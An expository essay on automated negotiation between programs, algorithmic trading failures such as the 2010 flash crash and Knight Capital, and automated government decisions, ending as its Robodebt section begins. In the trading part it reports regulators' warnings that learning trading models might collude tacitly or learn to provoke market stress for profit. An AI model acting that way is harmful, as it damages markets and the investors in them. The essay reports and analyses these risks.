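# Automated systems negotiating with each other, and what happens to human participation in decisions

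## How programs negotiate, and where a person can stand in the process, 1980 to 2000

Automated negotiation is an exchange of offers between computer programs that ends in an agreement or a breakdown. Computer scientists were writing such programs by 1980 to divide work between machines, and by the mid-1990s people were using them to bargain over goods such as mugs and cameras. Software now bids, bargains or reacts to other software in financial markets, online shops, company purchasing and insurance claims, and since 2025 it has also bought things for individual people. Each of these systems makes a choice that a person used to make or could at least argue about.

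On 30 October 1996, the MIT Media Laboratory gave 171 guests from industry three objects each, some play money and access to an electronic marketplace called Kasbah. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, illustrates how it worked with two users, Andy and Pattie. Andy sets up a program to sell his lunch pail and enters the price he hopes for and the lowest he would take. Pattie has a buying program with a first offer and the most she would pay. The two programs find each other and agree on a price, and Andy gets a pager message that his lunch pail has gone to Pattie for $53.

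Andy is a principal, a person or organisation for whom an agent acts. James Bond is his agent, software that acts for someone and chooses its own steps within limits the principal has set. The principal's recorded instructions and limits are the agent's mandate. The most important number in the mandate is the reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still rather deal than walk away.

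Andy's program and Pattie's bargained, because each could make the other an offer and either could refuse. Pricing programs at two rival shops instead watch each other's posted prices and adjust their own. They exchange no offers and make no agreement, yet prices can still settle above the competitive level, which economists call tacit collusion. A decision chain is a series of automated systems in which each acts on the output of the one before, without any bargaining. For example, one program scores a loan applicant, another turns the score into an interest rate, and a third sends the letter. People often confuse these three processes, but a person's position is different in each. Pattie has a program on her side, the shopper facing the two pricing programs has none, and the loan applicant is the person the chain is making a decision about.

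### Sharing out work: the Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposes a way for a network of computers to share the parts of a large problem with no machine in overall charge. Its example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some of the computers, or nodes, have sensors but little processing power, while others can process signals but have no sensors, so they have to find partners.

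Node 25, one of the processors, broadcasts a task announcement with four entries: what the job is and where node 25 is, which nodes may bid (those with a sensor, inside area A), what a bid must contain, and a deadline. The sensor nodes rank the announcements they receive, in this case by distance, and each waits until just before the nearest announcer's deadline in case a nearer one appears. Node 42 then bids by listing its position and its three sensors. Node 25 compares the bids, looks for a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends node 42 an award that names two of its three sensors. Node 25 is now the manager of that contract, and node 42 is the contractor, which does the work and sends back reports.

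Smith called the contract net protocol negotiation because it has no central controller, information flows both ways, each side judges that information from its own point of view, and a contract exists only when both sides have chosen each other. A strict reader might disagree because the protocol has no prices or counteroffers.

Bids in this system are binding, so a node that wins several contracts cannot decline any of them and must queue the work. Smith accepted the uneven load because letting nodes refuse would have required extra messages. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager in turn. Repeated subcontracting creates a decision chain, in which a node far down reports to the contractor directly above it and need not hold any information about the purpose of the whole job.

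All the nodes worked on one problem, so no designer had a reason to make a node misstate what it could do. People took part only at the start, when an engineer wrote the procedures for ranking announcements and bids for each type of task. If the engineer left one out, Smith's simulation software supplied a default.

### Who gives way next: the Zeuthen rule

Buyers and sellers share no such common problem. Their programs need some rule for who should give way next, and by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed one in 1930, and researchers later took it over for negotiating programs. Each side works out a number for its willingness to risk a breakdown:

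risk = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) / (value of own offer − value of no deal)

Each side's number is what it loses by giving in divided by what it loses if the talks fail. The side with the lower number has relatively more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes just enough to make the other side's number the lower one.

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 70, a seller will accept no less than 50, and each values a price by its distance from that limit. The buyer offers 52 and the seller asks 64. The buyer's own offer is worth 18 to it and the seller's is worth 6, so its risk number is the difference divided by the value of its own offer, 12/18, or 0.67. The seller's is 12/14, or 0.86. The buyer has the lower number, so it concedes. An offer of 56 would only make the two numbers equal, so the buyer goes to the next whole number, 57. The seller now has the lower number and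 drops to 62. The buyer then offers 59, the seller asks 60, and the buyer accepts. At 60 each side gains 10, which makes the product of their gains as large as possible, and the rule leads to that price whenever both sides follow it.

Each program needs information about what every price is worth to the other, but if the programs simply exchange this information, misreporting it is profitable. For example, a buyer who falsely claims a limit of 66 lowers the final price to 58.

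### Conceding against a clock

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, dropped that requirement. In their model, published in 1998, a program has its own limits and its own deadline to go on, and nothing private about the other side. Some of their tactics imitate the opponent's last moves, and some respond to how much of a resource is left. The simplest look only at the clock. By time t, the share of the way from its first offer to its reservation price that such a program has conceded is

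(t/T)^(1/β)

where T is the deadline and β sets how tough the program is. (Their full version adds a constant that shifts the first offer; with the constant at zero, this is what remains.) A program with β = 1 concedes at a steady rate. Below 1 it stays near its opening price and gives way late, a tactic that Faratin and his co-authors call Boulware. Above 1 it gives most of the ground away early, and they call it a Conceder.

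Suppose the buyer's program raises its offer from 30 to a reservation price of 70 by time T = 10, while the seller's lowers its offer from 90 to a reservation price of 50. They make a deal when their prices meet. If the concession setting β is 1 for both, the buyer offers 30 + 4t and the seller 90 − 4t, so they meet at 60 when t = 7.5. If only the seller's β is changed to 0.5, its price becomes 90 − 40(t/10)², which falls slowly at first, and the two meet near 62.9 at t = 8.2. The seller gains almost 3 by changing one setting. If the buyer's owner makes the same change, the price returns to 60, but the programs don't reach a deal until t = 8.7.

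So a tougher setting gets each side a better price whatever the other has chosen, but when both choose it, they reach the same price as before, only later. The delay is harmless in itself, but if the goods spoil or every message costs money, both sides end up worse off than if both had used the milder setting. If only one person has software that offers the tougher setting, the 2.9 is a small example of an agent quality gap, meaning a difference in outcome between people that comes only from one having a more capable agent.

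A deal is certain in this example only because the two programs share a deadline and their limits overlap. If the buyer's deadline were 8 and the seller's β were 0.1, the buyer would reach its limit of 70 at t = 8, when the seller's price was still nearly 86. The talks would fail even though any price between 50 and 70 was within both programs' limits.

In simulations by Faratin and colleagues, programs that conceded at a roughly steady rate did better on average than the toughest bargainers, which the researchers had expected to win. The simulations set nine groups of tactics against each other over a single price, in two hundred randomly drawn settings with long deadlines. The tough programs gained a lot on the deals they closed, but they closed far fewer. Once the researchers charged for each message, the tough programs fell behind even the soft ones. The researchers attributed their failed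 prediction to the mix of opponents in the test, so the ranking probably shouldn't be applied to other markets.

### Kasbah

The Kasbah system, which began with the idea of reinventing the classified ads (Chavez and Maes, *Kasbah*), already used much the same formula. Chavez (1997), in *Kasbah*, his thesis on the system, gives the share conceded as (t / time allowed)^N, where N is 1, 2 or 3, which is the formula above with β at 1, 1/2 or 1/3. The menu called these settings "anxious", "cool-headed" and "frugal" ("greedy" for sellers). Even the anxious program conceded only at a steady rate, and the other two left more of their conceding until late.

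The programs used only two messages. A program could ask another for its current price, or make a binding offer that the other answered with yes or no. The designers deliberately kept the exchange this simple because early tests suggested that people felt uneasy about handing a sale to a program they could not predict. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust limited how clever such an agent could be more than the state of AI did.

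During the six-hour trial in 1996, guests created 625 agents, and 510 of them made a deal. Most people chose the anxious setting. The results for mugs matched the formula. 90% of anxious buying agents got one, against 65% of frugal ones, and the anxious agents paid about $45 on average, while the frugal ones paid about $25. For most other goods, the frugal agents closed the larger share of deals, which the formula does not predict. A likely reason is that people kept interfering. The average user changed or deleted agents 6.5 times, so many of these prices depended on people's choices at the kiosks as well as on the agents' price curves. When one guest spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day, users rushed to change their watch-buying agents and the price of watches collapsed. It recovered after someone corrected the story.

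Some guests also bought more than they could pay for. Each agent kept to the limit in its own mandate, but no mandate limited the owner's total spending. Chavez and his co-authors considered letting an owner's agents share one budget, or linking three agents so that once one bought something, the other two would stop. They had left linking out of the trial because they thought it would take too long to teach.

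It is hard to say how far the trial's results apply to ordinary life, since the participants were symposium guests with play money. The researchers thought real money would not have changed the experiment fundamentally, but they also listed the play money among the reasons people overspent, which suggests it had at least some effect.

### The points at which a person can act

Chavez's thesis follows an invented student, Mike, who wants to sell a Prince CD. He tells his agent that he hopes for 15 dollars, will accept 7 and wants to sell within a week, and he picks the "anxious" setting. The next day, an email reports that his agent has dropped its price to 14, the best buyer is offering 10, and a rival seller is asking 12. Unhappy with this, Mike logs in and cuts the price to 11. A few hours later, his agent has a deal at 11 with a buyer named Drew. Mike writes to Drew to accept, Drew accepts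 too, and they meet to exchange the CD for the money.

Mike acts before the bargaining starts, while it runs, and before the deal takes effect. Buyers could also step in when an item's description was only a rough match. The buying agent sent its owner the question "Should I be negotiating?" and the owner answered yes or no, which could save someone from buying the wrong album.

People who study automation sort these positions by what the person can still stop. A person in the loop approves each decision, as Mike and Drew do when they confirm the sale. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it, as Mike does when he reads the report and changes the price. When people are out of the loop, nobody sees the decision before it takes effect. The deal itself came close to this in the 1996 trial, because a "yes" between two programs bound both before their owners' pagers went off.

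People can have less control over their agents in practice than in theory. Guests at the trial could in theory watch and correct their agents at any time, but they shared 20 kiosks and used them mostly during breaks of 30 to 60 minutes. Some skipped talks to keep an eye on their agents, which largely defeats the purpose of delegating. Guttman, Moukas and Maes, in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, offer a sensible test of when to delegate. The case for using an agent is stronger when it saves more time and money, when it prevents larger losses from missed opportunities, when preferences are easy to express, and when a poor decision does little damage. Buying a CD easily passes this test, but it is less clear that taking out a mortgage would.

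The software also influenced its users. Halfway through the trial, agents that seemed unlikely to close a deal paged their owners with advice. In one sample message, the agent suggests that the owner raise the maximum offer. This advice may well have been useful, but the maximum was the one part of the bargain that the buyer had settled alone.

The last point at which a person can act is after the deal, and Kasbah offered few ways to do so. Chavez told users that they had no legal obligation to honour their agents' deals and no official recourse if the other side backed out. He compared the system to a newspaper, which is not responsible for the people who advertise in it. A proposed blacklist would have allowed a user to keep an agent away from people who had let that user down. For a longer trial across MIT, the team planned a way to report people who broke their agents' deals.

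### A say in the bargain and a say in the rules

Mike decides only about his own CD and has no say in the rules that bind every user, though those rules also affect the price. In the 1996 marketplace, the agents took turns. On its turn, an agent requested the price of the best-placed counterpart and, if that price was better than its own, dealt at that price. If a seller's agent was asking 40 and a buyer's agent was offering 45, the item would sell for 45 on the seller's turn and for 40 on the buyer's. The designers made sure that no agent got a second turn before all the others had had one, but no user chose the rule, and probably few knew of it.

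Faratin and colleagues found by accident that who opened the talks affected the results of their simulations. In the first runs the client's program always opened, and clients did better than servers with every tactic. Part of the difference came from the arithmetic of the imitative tactics. The rest disappeared only when the researchers chose at random which side would open.

Rules can also affect whether bidding honestly is worthwhile. Suppose three couriers' programs bid 8, 9 and 11 dollars to carry a parcel, each at its true cost. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest courier would do better to guess its rivals' costs and bid just under 9. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, a rule named after the economist William Vickrey, no courier gains by bidding anything but its true cost, and the sender pays 9. Whoever runs the market chooses the rule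 for both the couriers and the sender.

Participation here means being heard before a decision, being able to contest it, or having a share in making it. It can apply to a person's own bargain or to the common rules, and a person can have plenty of say in the bargain with almost none in the rules. Kasbah's users were in that position, although the early testers got a hearing of sorts when their unease led the designers to simplify the agents. Accountability, by contrast, means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, can be challenged on it and bears consequences for it. If Chavez's newspaper comparison holds, the people who wrote Kasbah's rules would not have had to answer to anyone for a deal that went wrong.

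Some people have neither kind of say. Faratin and colleagues based their model on a plan to automate how British Telecom prepared quotes for business customers. A sales agent negotiates with a customer service agent over when the quote will be ready. The customer service agent bargains with outside agents over price, quality, speed and the penalty for breaking the contract, then picks one to check the customer's credit. A design agent then deals with a legal agent and, if the site needs a survey, a surveying agent. Every department has an agent in these talks, but the customer does not. If the credit check goes badly, the process ends and the customer gets no quote.

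## Financial markets move from traders to trading programs, 1987 to the present

By 1987, many American pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by following a formula for selling stock-index futures as the market fell. These are contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, so a fund could protect itself by selling futures and still keep its shares. The method was reasonable for one fund, but when many funds used it, each sale pushed prices down, and the lower prices triggered more sales.

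On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6%. The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, put much of the blame on mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. Some economists doubted this, partly because prices fell about as far in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. People still placed the insurers' orders in 1987, and in the days before the crash they had sold much less than the insurers' formulas called for. Over the next two decades, programs took over placing orders as well.

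### How an order book matches orders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $20.03 and 500 at $20.05, while the highest bid is $20.01. If a program sends an order to buy 400 shares at up to $20.05, it gets 300 at $20.03 and 100 at $20.05. Among sellers at the same price, the one whose order arrived first sells first. The incoming order trades at the price already in the book, much as a Kasbah agent on its turn dealt at its counterpart's price. This is bargaining only in a limited sense, because nobody makes a counteroffer to anyone in particular. But every order is a binding offer, which the sender can withdraw until someone accepts it.

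The spread is the two cents between the best bid and the best offer. A market maker offers to buy and to sell the same share at the same time, and earns the spread when both orders are filled. The market maker risks trading with someone who has better information. If the share is worth $20.10, a market maker who sells it at $20.03 loses seven cents. Economists call this adverse selection. Market-making programs limit it by cancelling and replacing their quotes whenever related prices move, which takes many messages. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) reports about 35 electronic messages a minute for the average large stock on the New York Stock Exchange at the start of 2001, and about 250 by the end of 2005.

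### What investors and brokers gained

A pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM used to hire a floor broker, who stood at the post where IBM traded and bought a little at a time over the day, using judgment to avoid driving up the price. Programs can split and time such an order more cheaply. By 2007, nearly every large broker offered these programs to its institutional clients, according to Hendershott and colleagues.

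Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but many other things changed in those years too. To test whether algorithmic trading was a cause, the three economists studied a change in how the exchange published its best prices. Until 2003, clerks on the New York floor typed them in by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then automated the process, starting with six large stocks on 29 January and finishing on 27 May. Programs could now react to a new price much sooner, and message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about half. Because stocks switched on different dates, the economists could compare those with automatic quotes to those still waiting for them.

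For large stocks, more algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads. The 2007 draft estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading cut market makers' losses to better-informed traders by about 1.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or roughly half a cent on a $45 share. Those losses are one part of the cost of a trade, which averaged only 3.62 basis points in these stocks, measured from the midpoint between bid and offer. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011), the published version, again found narrower spreads for large stocks in particular. The draft had no significant result for small stocks, though the test was weaker there because most of them switched at the very end.

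Market makers kept part of the gain. The researchers had expected competition between programs to reduce what market makers earned on each trade, but in the draft those earnings rose. Suppose, for example, that an investor pays 3 cents above the midpoint and the midpoint then rises by 2 cents, which leaves the market maker with 1 cent. If faster cancelling reduces the average rise after a trade to half a cent, the market maker can charge 2 cents and keep 1.5. The researchers suspected that few firms had good algorithms at first and that those firms therefore faced little competition. The exchange's human specialists, who had been responsible for quoting prices in each stock, took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks.

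### The race for speed

A program that cancels its orders quickly can still lose money if a rival's program is faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013; journal version 2015) that the exchanges' own rules create this problem, because an exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival.

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.03 when public news makes them worth $20.10. Its program sends a cancellation, and nine rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival makes seven cents a share from the news. Market makers cover these losses by quoting wider spreads, so ordinary investors pay for them.

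Any firm can improve its odds by buying a faster connection, whatever the others do. Once all ten have bought one, each firm's odds are one in ten again and all of them have paid. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues also studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Competition shortened the typical gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but hardly changed the profit from each gap, so firms had to be faster to earn about the same amount.

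They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A market maker's cancellation would work if it arrived at any point in the interval. If it came too late, the nine rivals would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards $20.10. Speed would still help, but a firm a tenth of a millisecond ahead would benefit only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond, or one thousandth of the interval. In a letter to the American futures regulator, the three economists added that batching would leave more orders waiting in the market and probably make small flash crashes less likely.

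The arithmetic above suggests that auctions would make speed much less valuable, even if traders raced to be last before each one closed, as some critics expect. A harder objection to answer is that one exchange cannot easily switch alone, because prices keep moving on rival exchanges between its auctions, and traders who want a guaranteed trade immediately will go elsewhere. Exchanges also sell fast connections and data feeds, so they have little reason to end the speed race. The American exchange IEX made a smaller change by delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update some resting orders before faster traders can trade against them.

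Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured how much the race costs, using message records from the London Stock Exchange that included the losers' failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each large stock, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The races cost less than half a basis point of all trading, which no individual saver would notice, but they estimated that this added up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. This is compatible with the results from New York, because Hendershott and his co-authors compared programs with clerks, while Budish and his co-authors compared today's exchanges with a better-designed one.

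### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official reconstruction of the flash crash, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities. It centres on the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500. Investors had been nervous all day about European government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

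At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. Someone at the company had set the program to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The order took about twenty minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

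Up to 2:41, the buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that trade very often and hold positions only briefly. Together they had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. They then began to sell, and by the end of 2:44 the E-mini had dropped about 3%. Volume rose as the programs traded more with each other, and this made the selling program sell faster. For example, under a rule to sell 9% of volume, a program sells 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 change hands. If programs pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

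Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. By the end of those fourteen seconds, the buy orders left in the book had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which owns the exchange. The software is designed to pause trading when a chain of stop orders, which become immediate sales once the price falls to a set level, would push the price too far at once. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and the price climbed to 1097 within three minutes.

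CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery, because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing makes that plausible, but it is hard to prove from one event, and such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices looked wrong, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed most buyers at once. Sell orders then matched with stub quotes, placeholder bids that market makers had posted at prices such as one cent and never expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow lost nearly 1,000 points before recovering much of the loss.

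After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier prices. An investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price therefore had to bear the loss. The exchanges chose the cutoff after the trade, without the investor's involvement. CME Group called for uniform standards that exchanges would set in advance.

### The argument over the cause

In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". The finance blogger Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found plenty of impressive graphs in the official account but few convincing answers. One reason for doubt is that the order of 75,000 contracts was only about 1.5% of the roughly 5.1 million E-minis traded that day. By the regulators' count, the program sold only about 35,000 of those contracts before the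 pause and the rest, more than half of the order, while prices were recovering.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) sorted the accounts trading the E-mini by how they behaved. It identified 16 high-frequency traders and 179 other intermediaries, along with more than a thousand accounts that were mainly buying and more than a thousand that were mainly selling. When prices fell on 6 May, the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern of holding small positions for short periods. This counts against the idea that their programs broke down, but it also means that traders who supplied much of the market's volume on a normal day were never likely to absorb a sale of this size.

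In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that his program placed large sell orders a little above the best offer, moved them as the market moved, and cancelled nearly all of them. Placing orders that one intends to cancel is called spoofing, and it can lower the price by making other traders believe that many people want to sell. Prosecutors estimated that on the day of the crash his orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of the visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

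A CFTC official said that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that day. But he had cancelled the orders by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same method on many days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. His guilty plea does not settle whether he caused the crash, because the prosecutors did not need to prove that he did. He is probably better seen as one source of pressure on a market that was already thin. In May 2010, Duffy told senators that the exchange's review had found no evidence of improper activity. The charges against Sarao came almost five years later.

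### Knight Capital loses $460 million in 45 minutes

Most programs in the flash crash followed their owners' instructions, but the failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was an ordinary software mistake. Knight, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's routing program took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The program still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors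 and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which sent child orders without stopping because it no longer had a count. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the routing program never received that information, so it kept acting on orders that were already finished.

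Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. They were on the loop, but no program stopped orders when the account went over its limit, and their monitoring screen gave no alarm and did not show the limit. Engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

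In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some outside investors got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones.

Knight might have lost much less if it had learned more from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

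### Why the fastest safeguards are automatic

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. These checks compare each order with limits on price, size and the firm's total exposure, and block it if it exceeds them. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first case under the rule, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

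Exchanges added safeguards of their own. In May 2010, the SEC told Congress that it was working with them on a rule to pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. The version that replaced the first pauses in 2013 requires each stock to trade within a band around its recent average price. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for fifteen seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The whole American stock market also has circuit breakers, which date from the reforms after 1987. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The SEC also banned stub quotes.

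European rules that took effect in 2018 require trading firms to test their algorithms, tell their regulator that they use them, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once with a kill switch. Firms must also identify in their transaction reports the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. This makes it easier to trace a bad trade, but when a firm names an algorithm, the regulator still has to find out who approved that algorithm.

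People set the limits in all these systems, but software applies them, and the events of 2010 and 2012 make it fairly clear why. The E-mini's last 12.75-point drop took about as long as a person needs to notice a number and press a key. Knight's staff had far more time, but they thought they had to understand the problem before they could stop it. An automatic limit can stop trading before anyone knows the cause. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to its order system, the program could have stopped within moments of the opening, and the engineers could have looked for the missing code afterwards.

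Automatic limits can cause problems too, because a simple price band triggers in the same way whether a software error or real news moved the price. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Pauses in some securities made others harder to price, so a safeguard that helps with one stock can cause trouble when it triggers in hundreds at once. The market-wide breakers worked more smoothly in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days during the first weeks of the pandemic. A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to read the news and talk to each other, while a five-second pause is mostly useful to other programs and to traders already at their screens.

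### Trading programs that learn

The selling rules behind the crashes of 1987 and 2010 were simple. Trading firms now also use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, and regulators have begun to ask how many such programs would interact in a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together, much as happened with portfolio insurance. It also said a model might learn that it makes more money in periods of stress and act to cause them, without anyone intending this. A related worry is tacit collusion between trading programs.

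These are mostly warnings about the future. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, British financial firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI, across their whole business and not only in trading, as fully autonomous decision-making. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. Monitoring is difficult partly because it is harder to predict what a model will do when it has learned its own rule. In 2010, a regulator could have asked the mutual fund company how its program would respond to a sudden rise in volume, and someone there could have found the answer in the program's settings. The people who built a learned model may have to run it to find out, and it may still behave differently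 when other programs in the market are reacting to it.

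## Government agencies automate decisions and public consultation, 2002 to 2026

Unlike a trading firm, which chooses to enter a market and can leave it, someone who needs unemployment benefit can't take the claim to a rival agency. The agency can often take money from that person's wages or tax refund if it decides it has overpaid. Governments automated such decisions because they handle millions of similar cases, and officials are slow, expensive and sometimes unfair.

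### From the caseworker to the system designer

Dutch officials once had a great deal of discretion in awarding student grants. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a department head who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. But they knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing.

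The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To print letters automatically, it needed standard types of decision, which in turn required standard information, so automating each step forced the agency to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

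Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographed the licence plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The new law removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing. At first, the agency left its telephone number off the notice.

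Bovens and Zouridis argued that the power to interpret the law had moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the software. A designer decides what a vague term means and which databases to connect. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects everyone the system covers, not just one caseworker's clients. A court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had coded the rules on travel expenses.

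The two scholars did not want the old officials back. Software does not consider whether someone came by car, and research they cite found that decisions were more often legally sound when software fully supported them. But they worried that parliament could not see the designers' choices and that a rigid program would treat unusual cases unjustly. To give people some say in the rules, they proposed that parliament review how agencies turn laws into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees and set up panels of users. They also wanted hardship clauses, which give people a say in their own cases by letting them raise circumstances that the program ignores. These measures help little unless someone at the agency has the authority to overrule the program.

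From 2012, the student grant agency's successor, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming the higher grant for those living away from their parents. The score depended on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. It did not use ethnicity, but investigators checked students with a migration background far more often than others. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and set aside about €61 million to repay roughly 10,000 students.

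### Notice, hearings and rules written in code

American law protects people from agencies in two main ways. An agency must generally give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides that person's case, and it must usually publish a draft and invite comments when it makes a general rule. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems weaken both protections, because the same software decides individual cases and, through its programmers' choices, makes rules.

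A notice of a decision is of little use if it doesn't explain which facts or rule led to it. A hearing may not help either, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they translate them into code, often by accident. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a public benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule imposed income limits that did not exist in law, which cut off Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for some cancer patients. Nobody had invited the public to comment on the incorrect rules, because they were officially considered software.

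Citron also criticised the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is owed. The test weighs the risk of error and what is at stake for the person against the cost of extra safeguards. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out why a program miscalculates a benefit, and each person affected loses $500. The inquiry is not worth the money for one person, but it is if the program makes the same mistake for 10,000 people, who lose $5 million between them. A judge who looks at one case at a time may weigh the $50,000 against only one person's $500.

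Her remedies included audit trails that record how a program reached each decision, and a duty on hearing officers to explain why they relied on it. Some countries have since given people a legal right to human review. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) objected more broadly that agencies are usually given so much power because they have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that hands its judgment to a program weakens the case for its own authority. This seems much less of a concern for a program that multiplies a weekly rate by a number of weeks, and Calo and Citron accept tools that strengthen what an agency is supposed to be good at.

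### Robodebt turns a tax figure into a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a programme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its chain of decisions began with tax data and ended with debt collection. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the programme came about.

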